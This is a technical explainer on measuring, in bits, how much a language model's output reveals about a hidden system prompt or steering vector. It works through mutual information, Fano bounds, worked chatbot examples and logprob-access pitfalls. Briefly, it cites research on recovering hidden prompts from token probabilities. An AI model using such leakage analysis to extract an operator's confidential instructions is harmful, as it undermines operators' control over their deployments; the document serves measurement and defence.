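# Estimating how much a language model's output reveals about a hidden state, using the model's own token probabilities

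## Information about a hidden state, and how token probabilities give it

A language model often writes under conditions that its readers cannot see. The most common is the system prompt, a block of instructions that a company places ahead of the conversation. Suppose a travel website's chatbot has a system prompt with one secret line telling the model to favour one of eight hotel chains. A customer who asks where to stay in Lisbon sees only the paragraph the model writes in reply. The amount this paragraph reveals about the favoured chain is a definite quantity, measured in bits. Anyone who can run the same model under all eight prompts can estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

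People try to recover hidden prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) considers an attacker who wants to do this and can obtain the log-probabilities of a fixed set of tokens at every step of the model's writing. The hotel customer has less information because they see only the finished text.

### Uncertainty in bits

The hidden state, S, is the condition the model writes under. Here it is the choice of chain. In other cases it might be a secret word, or a vector that an experimenter adds to the model's internal activations to change what it writes (steering). The candidate set is the list of hidden states considered possible, here the eight versions of the prompt. The prior gives each candidate a probability before anyone reads any text. If the customer has no reason to suspect one chain over another, each probability is 1/8. Y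 is the output, and a reader is any person, program or model that tries to infer S from Y.

Entropy measures how uncertain a reader is. It is the average of log₂ 1/p(s) over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂ [1/p(s)]

Eight equally probable chains give 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out. If one chain has probability 0.9 and the other seven share the remaining 0.1, the entropy is only 0.75 bits, because the reader can nearly guess the answer already. (Many papers use natural logarithms and so report nats; 1 nat is 1.443 bits.)

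After reading a text y, the reader should replace the prior with the posterior, p(s|y), which Bayes' rule supplies:

p(s|y) = p(s) p(y|s) / p(y)

Mutual information, I(S;Y), is the average reduction in entropy from this replacement. Suppose the eight chains fall into four price classes of two chains each, and the chatbot's answer always reveals the class but nothing more about the chain. Two equally probable chains then remain, so the remaining entropy is 1 bit. The reader started with 3 bits, so the mutual information is 2 bits.

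### The probability of a text

These calculations require p(y|s), the probability that the model writes exactly the text y when its hidden state is s. This probability is unknown for most systems, but a language model computes it as part of its normal operation.

The model proceeds by tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given everything so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; a sampling program picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, the conditional log-likelihood:

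log₂ p(y|s) = Σₜ log₂ p(yₜ | s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the chain rule. The sum includes the term for the end-of-answer token, because without it a short text and a longer text that begins with the same tokens would not count as separate outcomes.

The formula applies whether or not the model wrote y under s. One can put any candidate prompt in front of a finished text, run the model over the whole sequence and read off the probability it gave to each token of the text. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) does this on a large scale, feeding prompt and response to a model as one sequence and adding up the log-probabilities over the response tokens only. Its purpose is different, since it compares 552 public models by their scores on the same 10,000 prompt-response pairs. The procedure for a steering vector is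 the same, except that the experimenter adds the vector to the activations during the scoring run instead of putting a prompt in front of the text.

An answer might have three tokens, including the end marker. Under the prompt for chain A, the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, so the text has probability 0.08. Under the prompt for chain B, the middle token's probability is only 0.05 and the other two are unchanged, so the text has probability 0.02. The text is four times as probable under A as under B, a difference of 2 bits that comes entirely from the middle token.

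The scores must describe the process that produced the text. When Oyama and colleagues generate responses for their validation experiments, they follow the common practice of sampling only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step, and among those only from the most probable ones that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. Texts drawn this way come from a trimmed distribution, so an exact calculation of the kind described here would have to trim and rescale the scores in the same way.

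*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual situation, in which researchers have samples from two related variables but not the distributions behind them, so they train a neural network to approximate what is missing. The network may be a decoder, which approximates the posterior, or a critic, which approximates the logarithm of p(y|s)/p(y). Training can become unstable, as *ML-PWS* (2025) explains. A language model with a list of candidates requires no such training.

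### From scores to mutual information

The calculation also needs the marginal likelihood p(y), the probability of the text when the hidden state is unknown. It is the average of p(y|s) over the candidate set, weighted by the prior. For the hotel chatbot, this means scoring each text eight times and averaging the probabilities, not their logarithms.

Once we know p(y), we can compute the log-ratio log₂ (p(y|s)/p(y)) for each pair of a hidden state s and a text y written under it. Suppose the three-token answer above has probability 0.08 under chain A and 0.02 under each of the other seven. Then p(y) is 0.0275, and if A is the true state, the log-ratio is log₂ (0.08/0.0275), or 1.54 bits. The mutual information is the average log-ratio over hidden states drawn from the prior and texts drawn from the model under those states. There are too many possible texts to enumerate, so in practice we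 estimate this average from a sample, which introduces sampling error.

Scoring the text once with no prompt would replace the eight runs, but it can overestimate the leak. Oyama and colleagues use this shortcut in their main experiments, where the prompts are too varied to list, and check it on 26 models against an average over ten randomly reassigned prompts. The two estimates correlate at 0.81 across models. That is reasonable support for comparing models, which is their purpose, but they say they do not expect the values to agree, and measuring a leak in bits requires the value. An upper bound that Poole and colleagues review shows the direction of the error: if the texts come from the model, replacing p(y) with any other distribution q(y) adds to the result the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of mismatch that is never negative. Suppose all eight hotel prompts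 also order the chatbot to answer in Portuguese. Every answer would then be very improbable under an empty prompt and would produce a very large log-ratio, even though the customer would learn nothing about the chain from the language.

The mean log-ratio is one of three ways to write the same quantity:

I(S;Y) = mean of log₂ [p(y|s) / p(y)]

I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S)

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y)

The middle line is the entropy of the output minus its average entropy once the hidden state is fixed. The last line is the prior entropy minus the mean posterior entropy, the form used in the price-class example. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a survey of how to choose experiments that will give informative data, includes all three expressions. Statisticians in that field call the quantity expected information gain, and its use as a criterion goes back to Dennis Lindley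 in 1956.

Learning the hotel chain reduces uncertainty about the text by the same amount, on average, as reading the text reduces uncertainty about the chain. This follows from Bayes' rule, which can be rearranged as p(y|s)/p(y) = p(s|y)/p(s). The factor by which a hidden state raises the probability of a text is also the factor by which the text raises the probability of that hidden state. In the three-token example, chain A raises the text's probability from 0.0275 to 0.08, a factor of 2.9, and the text raises A's probability from 0.125 to 0.364, also a factor of 2.9. The logarithm of either ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and averaging each of them gives an entropy, apart from a minus sign. The left side of the equation gives entropies of texts, and the right side gives entropies of hidden states.

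The price-class example confirms this if we keep only the part of the answer that names the class. Each class then has probability 1/4 overall and probability 1 under the right prompt, so every log-ratio is 2 bits. Fixing the prompt reduces the output's entropy from 2 bits to 0, and seeing the output reduces the hidden state's entropy from 3 bits to 1.

The three expressions are mathematically equal, but they are not equally convenient. When the output is a single token, the output entropies are easy to compute by summing over every possible answer. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) does this. It averages the model's answer distributions over many inputs, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average of the separate entropies. The entropy of a whole paragraph may be hundreds of bits,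 nearly all of it ordinary variation in wording unrelated to hotels, so the leak is a small difference between two large numbers. The log-ratio avoids this by comparing probabilities of the same text, so whatever is equally probable under every prompt cancels before any averaging. The posterior form makes the upper limit on the leak obvious. A text cannot remove more uncertainty than there was, so I(S;Y) never exceeds H(S). For eight candidates H(S) is at most 3 bits, so an estimate of 5 bits would mean a bug.

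Mutual information is the average reduction in entropy from observing data, and Huan and colleagues point out that an individual outcome need not reduce entropy. For example, if two hidden states have prior probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a text is nine times as probable under the rarer one, the posterior is 0.5 for each and the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. If the more common state is the true one, the log-ratio for that state and text is about −0.85 bits, and the text has misled a reader who updated correctly.

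### What no reader can exceed

Whatever a reader does with the text, the resulting guess depends on the hidden state only through the text. From this alone follows the data-processing inequality:

I(S; guess) ≤ I(S;Y)

No processing of Y can add information about S. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use this fact to prove limits that hold for every algorithm. Here it means that neither a customer with a hunch nor a classifier trained on a million transcripts can extract more information about S from Y than Y contains.

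The inequality assumes that the reader learns about S only through Y. If an attacker can query log-probabilities, Y must include them, because an upper bound calculated for the text alone does not apply to that attacker. Likewise, if a reader chooses follow-up questions, Y must include the whole transcript, both questions and answers. If the customer asks the same question in n fresh conversations, with the secret line unchanged, the n answers together reveal at most n times as much information about S as one answer.

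Fano's inequality turns bits into error rates. Let M be the number of candidates, Pₑ the probability that the guess is wrong, and H₂(Pₑ) the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. Then

H(S|Y) ≤ H₂(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M − 1)

Scarlett and Cevher explain it as two questions. Someone who holds the guess and wants the truth can first ask whether the guess is right, which settles H₂(Pₑ) bits of uncertainty. Only if it is wrong, a fraction Pₑ of the time, does anything remain, and then at most M − 1 candidates are left. So if much uncertainty survives the reading, the reader must often be wrong. With equally probable candidates there is a looser form that is easier to use:

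Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(S;Y) + 1) / log₂ M

For 1,024 candidates and a leak of 2 bits, every reader errs at least 70 per cent of the time. With two candidates, the looser form gives no useful bound because its right-hand side is never positive. The full inequality is then needed, and for equal priors it becomes H₂(Pₑ) ≥ 1 − I(S;Y). With a leak of 0.1 bits, a reader can guess correctly at most 68 per cent of the time. With 0.01 bits, the limit is still almost 56 per cent.

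Fano's inequality says what accuracy the bits do not rule out, and the accuracy actually attainable may be a good deal lower. When the posterior is available there is no need to settle for the bound. For a given text, a guess of s is right with probability p(s|y), so the best policy is to name the candidate with the largest posterior probability, and its accuracy is the mean over texts of that largest value:

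best-guess accuracy = Σ p(y) maxₛ p(s|y)

*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) gives this formula for an attacker who has one guess at a secret. In the price-class example, the largest posterior is always 1/2, so a reader who guesses as well as possible is right half the time. Fano's inequality, applied to the same 1 bit of remaining entropy, gives an upper bound of 85.6 per cent on the reader's accuracy.

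Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a system leaked, because the secret may have been easy to guess in the first place. *Self-Defense* (Athanasiou, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2024) is a paper on quantitative information flow, the study of how much a system's visible behaviour reveals about a secret. It separates these two reasons for an attacker's success by comparing the accuracy of the best guess before and after seeing the output. For the hotel chains, accuracy rises from 12.5 to 50 per cent, a fourfold gain.

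Reading an answer can also fail to improve the reader's guess even when the mutual information is above zero. Suppose chain A has prior probability 0.9 and chain B 0.1, and the chatbot mentions breakfast always under B and one time in six under A. An answer without breakfast must come from A, and an answer with breakfast still leaves A more likely, at 0.6. The reader therefore guesses A every time and is right 90 per cent of the time, the same as without reading the answer, although the mutual information is 0.23 bits. A reader who was placing bets or collecting several answers could use that information, but a reader with one answer and one guess cannot, so both the improvement in guessing and the mutual information are worth reporting.

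Every number in this section depends on the candidate set and the prior. If the website had really used a ninth prompt, the calculation would still spread the whole posterior over the eight wrong ones, and nothing in the result would reveal the error. A customer who wants to identify the chain but doesn't know how the secret line is phrased must consider many possible prompts for each chain. The right likelihood for "chain A" is then an average over those phrasings, which is how Huan and colleagues treat nuisance parameters, unknowns that affect the data but are not of interest themselves. Scoring with only the true phrasing assumes that the reader knows it, which a real customer would not.

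A real customer also lacks the model, which is the larger gap. The ceiling is what a reader would gain on average by running the same network under every candidate prompt and applying Bayes' rule without error. If a reader instead ends up with beliefs q(s|y), their average gain is I(S;Y) minus the average KL divergence of q(s|y) from the true posterior, an identity that Poole and colleagues use to derive a lower bound. For example, a reader of the price-class answers might correctly narrow the field to two chains, then put 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other on a hunch that is right half the time. This reader gains 1.26 of the available 2 bits on average. A reader who ignores the text gains nothing, and one who is confidently mistaken can end up worse off than with the prior. A low mutual information therefore means that no reader can learn much on average, given the stated candidates and prior,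 whereas a high one shows only that the evidence is in the text for a reader equipped to find it.

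## Four secret prompts: the full calculation with numbers

This example shows every step of the calculation with invented probabilities and is small enough to check by hand. A customer asks a travel chatbot where to stay in Lisbon, and it must answer with the name of one district: Alfama, Baixa or Chiado. The operator has given the chatbot one of four secret prompts. Three each favour one district, and the fourth is neutral. The customer knows the wording of all four and considers them equally likely. We assume that each name is a single token and that the answer always ends after it, so the end marker has probability 1 and doesn't affect the calculation.

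| Secret prompt | Alfama | Baixa | Chiado |
|---|---|---|---|
| pro-Alfama | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| pro-Baixa | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| pro-Chiado | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| neutral | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| average of the four | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

### The exact answer

The bottom row is the marginal likelihood, p(y). For Alfama it is (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 1/3)/4 = 1/3, and the other two columns contain the same four numbers in a different order, so they also average 1/3. The three districts are therefore equally likely to someone who doesn't know the prompt, and the entropy of the answer is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

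Under the pro-Alfama prompt, the entropy of the answer is lower:

0.7 log₂(1/0.7) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) = 1.157 bits

The pro-Baixa and pro-Chiado prompts give the same figure, and the neutral prompt gives 1.585 bits. The mean of the four is 1.264 bits, so

I(S;Y) = 1.585 − 1.264 = 0.321 bits

Identifying the prompt takes 2 bits, so one answer gives the customer about a sixth of the information needed. Forgetting to subtract the 1.264 bits would make the leak look five times as large. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) estimate such quantities by sampling in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, but sampling is unnecessary here because there are only twelve probabilities. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) also sum over every possible answer in *BED-LLM*, a method for choosing informative questions. They can do this because their questions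 are multiple-choice. They warn against dropping the subtracted term, as several earlier methods did by assuming that the hidden state determines the answer.

Bayes' rule gives the same result from the customer's side. If the answer is Alfama, the posterior is 0.525 for the pro-Alfama prompt, 0.25 for the neutral one, 0.15 for pro-Chiado and 0.075 for pro-Baixa. The best guess is the prompt that favours the district in the answer, which is right 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The entropy of this posterior is 1.679 bits, 0.321 less than the original 2.

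### The procedure for longer outputs

Nobody can list every possible paragraph, so for real outputs we sample. With K candidate hidden states and N outputs, the procedure is:

1. Draw a hidden state s from the prior.
2. Run the model under s and sample an output y. Save its tokens as well as its text.
3. Score y under each of the K candidates, including s itself, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
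4. Combine the K scores into log₂ p(y), using the log-sum-exp formula below.
5. Compute the log-ratio, log₂ p(y|s) − log₂ p(y).
6. Repeat from step 1 until there are N log-ratios. Their mean is the estimate of the mutual information, and their standard deviation divided by √N is its standard error.

Suppose we run this four times on the Lisbon chatbot. The pro-Alfama prompt produces Alfama, for a log-ratio of log₂(0.7 ÷ 1/3) = 1.07 bits. The neutral prompt produces Baixa, for 0 bits, because Baixa is as probable under that prompt as it is on average. The pro-Chiado prompt produces Alfama, which is misleading and scores −0.74 bits. The pro-Baixa prompt produces Baixa, for 1.07 bits. The mean is 0.351 bits, which is close to the true 0.321 only by luck, because the standard error with four samples is about 0.45 bits. A thousand samples would reduce that to 0.028 bits.

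Step 4 needs some care because the probabilities of long texts are extremely small. A text of a few hundred tokens can easily have a log₂-probability of −1,200, and 2⁻¹²⁰⁰ is below the smallest number that ordinary double-precision arithmetic can hold. The computer rounds it to zero and then fails when it takes the logarithm. Log-sum-exp avoids this by factoring out the largest score, m, before leaving the logarithmic scale:

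log₂ p(y) = m + log₂ Σ p(s) 2^(score of s − m)

If the four scores are −1,200, −1,203, −1,210 and −1,201, subtracting the largest leaves 0, −3, −10 and −1. Raising 2 to these powers gives 1, 0.125, 0.001 and 0.5, which average 0.406. The base-2 logarithm of that average is −1.30, so log₂ p(y) is −1,200 − 1.30 = −1,201.30. If the true candidate is the one that scored −1,200, the log-ratio is 1.30 bits.

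p(y) is the average of the whole text's probabilities under the four prompts. Averaging the four probabilities at each token and then multiplying the averages gives the wrong value. Suppose the Lisbon chatbot names two districts, choosing each independently from the same row of the table. The probability of "Alfama, Alfama" is the average of 0.49, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.11, which is 0.163. Multiplying the averages gives 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.111. This is too low because the first Alfama makes the pro-Alfama prompt more likely, which raises the probability of a second Alfama from 1/3 to 0.488.

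Each output needs K scoring passes, one for each prompt, so a thousand outputs need 4,000 passes with four prompts and 100,000 with a hundred. A scoring pass is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, whereas it has to generate them one after another. The run that generated the text has already computed one of the K scores. Reusing that score would save a pass, but this is usually not worth doing, for reasons explained below.

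### Three ways to average the same samples

The log-ratio depends on two random draws, the hidden state and the output. In the Lisbon example, it is 1.07, 0, −0.74 or −1.74 bits, with probabilities 0.525, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.075. The standard deviation of a single sample is 0.898 bits, nearly three times the quantity we want to estimate.

We can sample the hidden state as before but replace the sampled answer with an exact average over all three answers. Each favouring prompt then contributes 0.428 bits and the neutral prompt contributes 0. The mean is still 0.321 bits, but the standard deviation falls to 0.185. This is Rao-Blackwellization, which lowers variance by replacing a sampled quantity with its exact expectation.

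Alternatively, we can keep the answer fixed and average over the hidden states, weighted by the posterior. With equally likely candidates, this equals the prior entropy minus the posterior entropy. Every answer in the example leaves 1.679 bits of uncertainty, so every sample gives 0.321 bits and the standard deviation is 0.

| Estimator | What each sample contributes | Standard deviation (bits) | Samples for a standard error of 0.01 bits |
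|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 1.07, 0, −0.74 or −1.74 | 0.898 | about 8,060 |
| Sum over the vocabulary | 0.428 or 0 | 0.185 | about 344 |
| Posterior entropy | 0.321 | 0 | 1 |

The posterior-entropy estimator's standard deviation is zero only because the table is symmetric. If we remove the pro-Chiado prompt and keep the other three, Alfama becomes more informative than Chiado, and the posterior entropies differ. The mutual information is then 0.232 bits, and the estimator's standard deviation is 0.075, which is still small. The estimator needs only the K scores from step 3, so it is worth computing alongside the log-ratio.

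For a sampled text of more than one token, the estimator sums over the vocabulary at every position to get the exact KL divergence between the next-token distribution under the hidden state and the overall one, then adds up these divergences along the text. Amini and colleagues developed it to compare two language models by their KL divergence. It also works for mutual information, which is an average of KL divergences, one for each hidden state, between the model's outputs under that state and its outputs overall. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator has the right expected value and a variance no greater than that of the plain log-ratio. It is also never negative, whereas 22.5 per cent of single log-ratios are negative in the Lisbon example.

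The extra arithmetic is minor because the model already computes the whole next-token distribution. But when we estimate a leak, one of the two distributions is a mixture over hidden states, which must be weighted by their posterior probabilities given the tokens so far. After a first Alfama, for example, the pro-Alfama prompt gets weight 0.525, not 0.25. The improvement on ordinary text will probably be smaller than the fivefold improvement in the Lisbon example. When Amini and colleagues compared GPT-2, a small model, before and after training it to write favourable film reviews, using the whole distribution reduced the standard deviation with one sample from 0.16 to 0.11.

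### A different list or prior gives a different answer

Suppose the customer learns that the operator never uses the neutral prompt. The three remaining prompts still produce each district a third of the time on average, so the output entropy is still 1.585 bits. The mean entropy given the prompt falls to 1.157 bits because the average no longer includes the neutral prompt, and the mutual information rises to 0.428 bits. The customer's best guess of the prompt is right 70 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. The figures change because the customer has ruled out one prompt, while the chatbot and the other three prompts stay the same.

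Replacing the neutral prompt with one that always answers Alfama gives 0.632 bits, nearly twice the original figure. An estimate of how much the pro-Alfama prompt leaks therefore means little unless it states which alternatives the reader has in mind. The list must include the neutral prompt if the reader mainly wants to know whether the chatbot has a secret preference, but should omit it if the reader already knows that it has one.

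The prior matters as much as the list. If the neutral prompt has probability w and the other three share the rest equally, the mutual information is (1 − w) × 0.428 bits. A trusting customer who puts 0.9 on the neutral prompt can expect to learn only 0.043 bits from an answer. (This customer also begins with less uncertainty, 0.63 bits instead of 2.)

An operator who wants to limit leaks usually can't know what each customer suspects. The relevant figure is then the channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any prior can produce on a given candidate set:

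C = max over p(s) of I(S;Y)

For the four Lisbon prompts, the capacity is 0.428 bits. The prior that achieves it puts 1/3 on each prompt that favours a district and nothing on the neutral one. We can check that no other prior does better by comparing each prompt's average log-ratio with the current mutual information. Shifting a little weight towards a prompt raises the mutual information only if that prompt's average is higher. Here the average equals the mutual information, 0.428 bits, for the three district prompts and is 0 for the neutral one, so no such shift raises it.

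The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard way to find the maximum, turns this test into an update rule. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by 2 raised to that candidate's average log-ratio, rescales the results to sum to 1, and repeats. If all four prompts start at 0.25, the first round lowers the neutral prompt's probability to about 0.20, and later rounds drive it towards zero.

None of this requires running the model again if the experimenter has kept the scores. The experimenter recomputes p(y) with the new prior, then weights each sampled pair in proportion to the new probability of its hidden state divided by the old one. This works badly if the new prior puts much weight on a state sampled only a few times, and it doesn't work at all for a state that was never sampled.

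Capacity does not depend on the prior, but it still depends on the list of candidate prompts. Adding a candidate can raise the capacity or leave it unchanged, as the neutral prompt does, but can never lower it, because a prior can give the new candidate zero weight. The capacity of a short list therefore may not limit how much the output reveals when prompts missing from the list are also possible.

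### Access to the probabilities

Step 3 needs the probability of an existing text under a prompt that may not have produced it. This is routine with open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download. vLLM, an open-source program for running such models, has a setting called `prompt_logprobs` that returns the log-probability of every token in a text the user supplies. An automated answer on the vLLM forum, under *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, lists scoring completions without generating new tokens among its uses. Steering experiments need direct access to the model anyway, since the experimenter has to reach its activations.

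Commercial interfaces give less access to token probabilities. OpenAI's chat interface returns log-probabilities only for the tokens the model has just written and for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*. For the Lisbon example, one could send the question once under each of the four prompts and read the whole table from the replies, as long as the three districts are among the top 20 tokens. This wouldn't work for a paragraph, because the interface has no option for scoring an existing reply under the other prompts.

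According to the same page, the interface reports −9999.0 in place of a token's log-probability if the token is outside the top 20. Treating this placeholder as a measurement can ruin the estimate. If the interface returns −9999.0 for the prompt that produced an answer and a real log-probability for another prompt, the log-ratio is roughly −9,999 nats. One such answer in a thousand shifts the mean by −10 nats, or about −14 bits, when the whole secret in this example contains only 2 bits.

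OpenAI's older completions interface was better suited to the task. Its reference page, *Create completion*, describes options to echo the prompt, return log-probabilities, and send tokens instead of text. But the page lists only three old models. OpenAI had already labelled the interface "legacy" in its *GPT-4 API general availability* announcement and said it had no plans to release new models there. A third-party list, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives 28 September 2026 as the end date for all three. They no longer appear in OpenAI's own list of upcoming retirements, which is consistent with that date.

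Newer models don't reliably return log-probabilities, even for the tokens they write themselves. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log-probabilities for written tokens from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When they asked GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives per position, they got server errors, though one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. Requests to other models in the GPT-5 series failed with the message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, received an empty list instead of log-probabilities whenever the reply had to follow a fixed data format. For now, only people who use open-weight models or work for the company that holds the weights can apply the full procedure to paragraphs.

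### Scoring with the wrong sampling rule

The calculation works only with the probabilities the sampling program used. A network produces a raw score for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Most systems then change these probabilities before drawing a token. A temperature T raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1, so temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the likelier tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, p, and discards the rest.

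At a temperature of 0.5, the Lisbon probabilities are squared and rescaled. The pro-Alfama row becomes 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019, while the neutral row doesn't change. The chatbot favours its secret district more strongly, so each answer leaks 0.805 bits. An analyst who scores these answers with the plain softmax probabilities will get 0.663 bits on average. This underestimates the leak at 0.5 and is about twice the 0.321 bits leaked at a temperature of 1.

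Top-p sampling causes a similar error. With p = 0.8, the pro-Alfama prompt can produce only Alfama and Baixa, with probabilities 0.778 and 0.222. The answer Chiado therefore rules out that prompt, but the plain softmax scores still give it a posterior probability of 7.5 per cent. The true leak is 0.616 bits, while the plain softmax scores give 0.502 bits.

Both errors are underestimates, for the same reason. If we use the same wrong scoring rule for every candidate and average those scores to get p(y), the scores still define a posterior over the candidates, though an inaccurate one. The estimate is the average gain of a reader with those beliefs, so it is a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error.

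The protection disappears if we score the true candidate differently from the rest, which can happen if we reuse the log-probability from the run that generated the text. Suppose that run used top-p sampling with p = 0.95 and returned rescaled probabilities, while the scoring runs return plain ones. The rescaling can add up to log₂(1/0.95), or 0.074 bits, per token. Over 300 tokens, that could add 22 bits of false leak.

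Software defaults make this mistake easy. vLLM's *V1 guide* says that the current version returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output by default, before temperature, top-p or any penalties are applied. A setting called logprobs-mode switches to the processed values. *vLLM V0 to V1*, an account of what went wrong when a team moved its training runs to the new version, lists a difference in what the returned log-probabilities mean first among the possible causes.

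Two programs can also disagree because of ordinary numerical differences. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user who scored the same model in vLLM and in Hugging Face's software reported relative errors below 1 per cent. Errors of this size can matter, because 1 per cent of a 600-bit log-likelihood is 6 bits. It is safer to score all K candidates with the same program and settings, even though this takes one extra pass.

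If the experimenter controls the sampling, the simplest choice is a temperature of 1 with no trimming, because plain softmax scores are then correct. The result describes the chatbot under those settings. To measure a chatbot that customers use at a temperature of 0.5, the experimenter has to sample at 0.5 and apply the same transformation to the full distribution at each position when scoring. This is impossible if the provider doesn't disclose its sampling rule. One participant in the GPT-5.2 thread claims that OpenAI's interface used to force top-p to 0.98 and may now silently ignore the value the user sends. The claim is unconfirmed, but an outsider would find it hard to rule out.

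### Reproducing the text and the condition

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has one standard way to split any string, but a model can produce other splits. It might write "Lisbon" as a single token or as "Lis" followed by "bon", which look identical as text. If the experimenter saves only the text and tokenizes it again for scoring, they may score a sequence that the model didn't write. Errors can also arise at the boundary between prompt and answer, because the tokenizer may merge a space at the end of the prompt with the first word of the answer.

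Saving the tokens solves this, but it slightly changes what we measure. Suppose that under prompt A the model writes the word as a single token with probability 0.3 and as the split version with probability 0.02, and that under prompt B the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.001. The split version favours A by a factor of 20, or 4.3 bits. A customer who sees only the word can't tell which version the model wrote, so for them the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.301, a difference of 0.09 bits. The tokens determine the text, so the mutual information for the tokens is at least as large as for the text. It is therefore still an upper limit on what a reader of the text can learn.

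The hidden condition must also be the same in the scoring run as it was when the text was generated, and the experimenter's notes may leave much of it out. A chat template turns the conversation into one long sequence, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Some templates also insert a default system prompt or today's date. If the scoring run omits the marker that opens the model's turn, or puts the secret line in the customer's message, it scores the text under a different condition from the one that produced it. With steering, the experimenter must likewise add the vector with the same strength, at the same layer and at the same token positions.

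Suppose a bad template weakens the effect of the secret prompts, so that every probability in the scoring runs is halfway between the correct value and 1/3. The estimate then falls from 0.321 to 0.237 bits. Because 0.237 is a plausible value, an operator might accept it and conclude that the chatbot reveals less about its secret prompt than it does.

If the model reasons in text the reader cannot see, even a perfect template is not enough, because the probability of the visible answer is an average over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

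Two checks catch most of these errors. The experimenter can compare each token's log-probability from the run that generated the text with its log-probability from the scoring run under the same prompt. With matching settings, the two should agree up to numerical noise, and the first large discrepancy usually shows where the problem is. A mean log-ratio clearly below zero is also a warning, because mutual information cannot be negative. In the Lisbon experiment, for example, the mean would be −0.81 bits if a bug caused the pro-Alfama answers to be scored with the pro-Baixa row, the pro-Baixa answers with the pro-Chiado row, and the pro-Chiado answers with the pro-Alfama row.

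The experimenter also knows the true hidden state behind every sample, and so can test whether the posteriors are calibrated. When the calculation gives its best guess a probability of 52.5 per cent, that guess should be right 52.5 per cent of the time. If the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.5 but scored with plain softmax probabilities, it would be right 68 per cent of the time. A few hundred samples are enough to detect that gap.

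## A hidden input or target word: choosing prompts and playing twenty questions

The Lisbon calculation was exact because the chatbot had only three possible answers. Sorensen and colleagues used the same sum over short answers to choose a prompt without an answer key, and Choudhury and colleagues used it to choose the next question in a guessing game. Neither group was measuring a leak, but their experiments show how the formula behaves when a model's probabilities have to describe something other than the model's own output.

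### Ranking prompts without an answer key

One can give a model the same task in many ways. To find out whether a film review is favourable, one can ask directly, present the review as a test question, or put it in a piece of Python code. The model's accuracy can differ a lot between these prompt templates, and finding the best one normally requires examples with known answers. Sorensen and colleagues wanted to choose a template without such examples.

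In their set-up, the hidden state is the input placed in the template, such as a particular review x, and the output is the model's one-token answer. For each template they run the model on N inputs and compute

I ≈ H( (1/N) Σ p(y|xₙ) ) − (1/N) Σ H( p(y|xₙ) )

They then keep the template with the highest value. To get p(y|x), they add up the probabilities of all tokens that begin the same answer ("Yes", "yes", "ye"), discard tokens that begin no permitted answer, and rescale the rest to sum to 1.

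Suppose half the reviews are favourable, and the model answers "positive" with probability 0.9 for those and 0.1 for the others. Averaged over all the reviews, the two answers are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The answer to each review has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the template scores the difference, 0.531 bits. A template that makes the model answer "positive" with probability 0.9 for every review scores 0. The criterion therefore favours templates under which the model puts most of its probability on one answer for each input, but spreads it evenly across the answers on average.

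The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so if a confusing template made the model swap the two labels, the score would still be 0.531 bits, while accuracy would fall from 100 per cent to 0. Sorensen and colleagues think this would be rare because they expect GPT-3, the largest model they tested, to be well calibrated, and so usually right when it is confident. They reason that networks lose calibration when trained on the same data many times, and they calculate that GPT-3 was trained on its data only 1.57 times on average.

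They also use the data-processing inequality to argue that each template's score is a lower bound on the information the input carries about the answer, so the highest score is the tightest bound. This argument holds only if the model's probabilities are the true probabilities of the correct answers. If the model is overconfident, a template can score a full bit on reviews that contain no information about the film.

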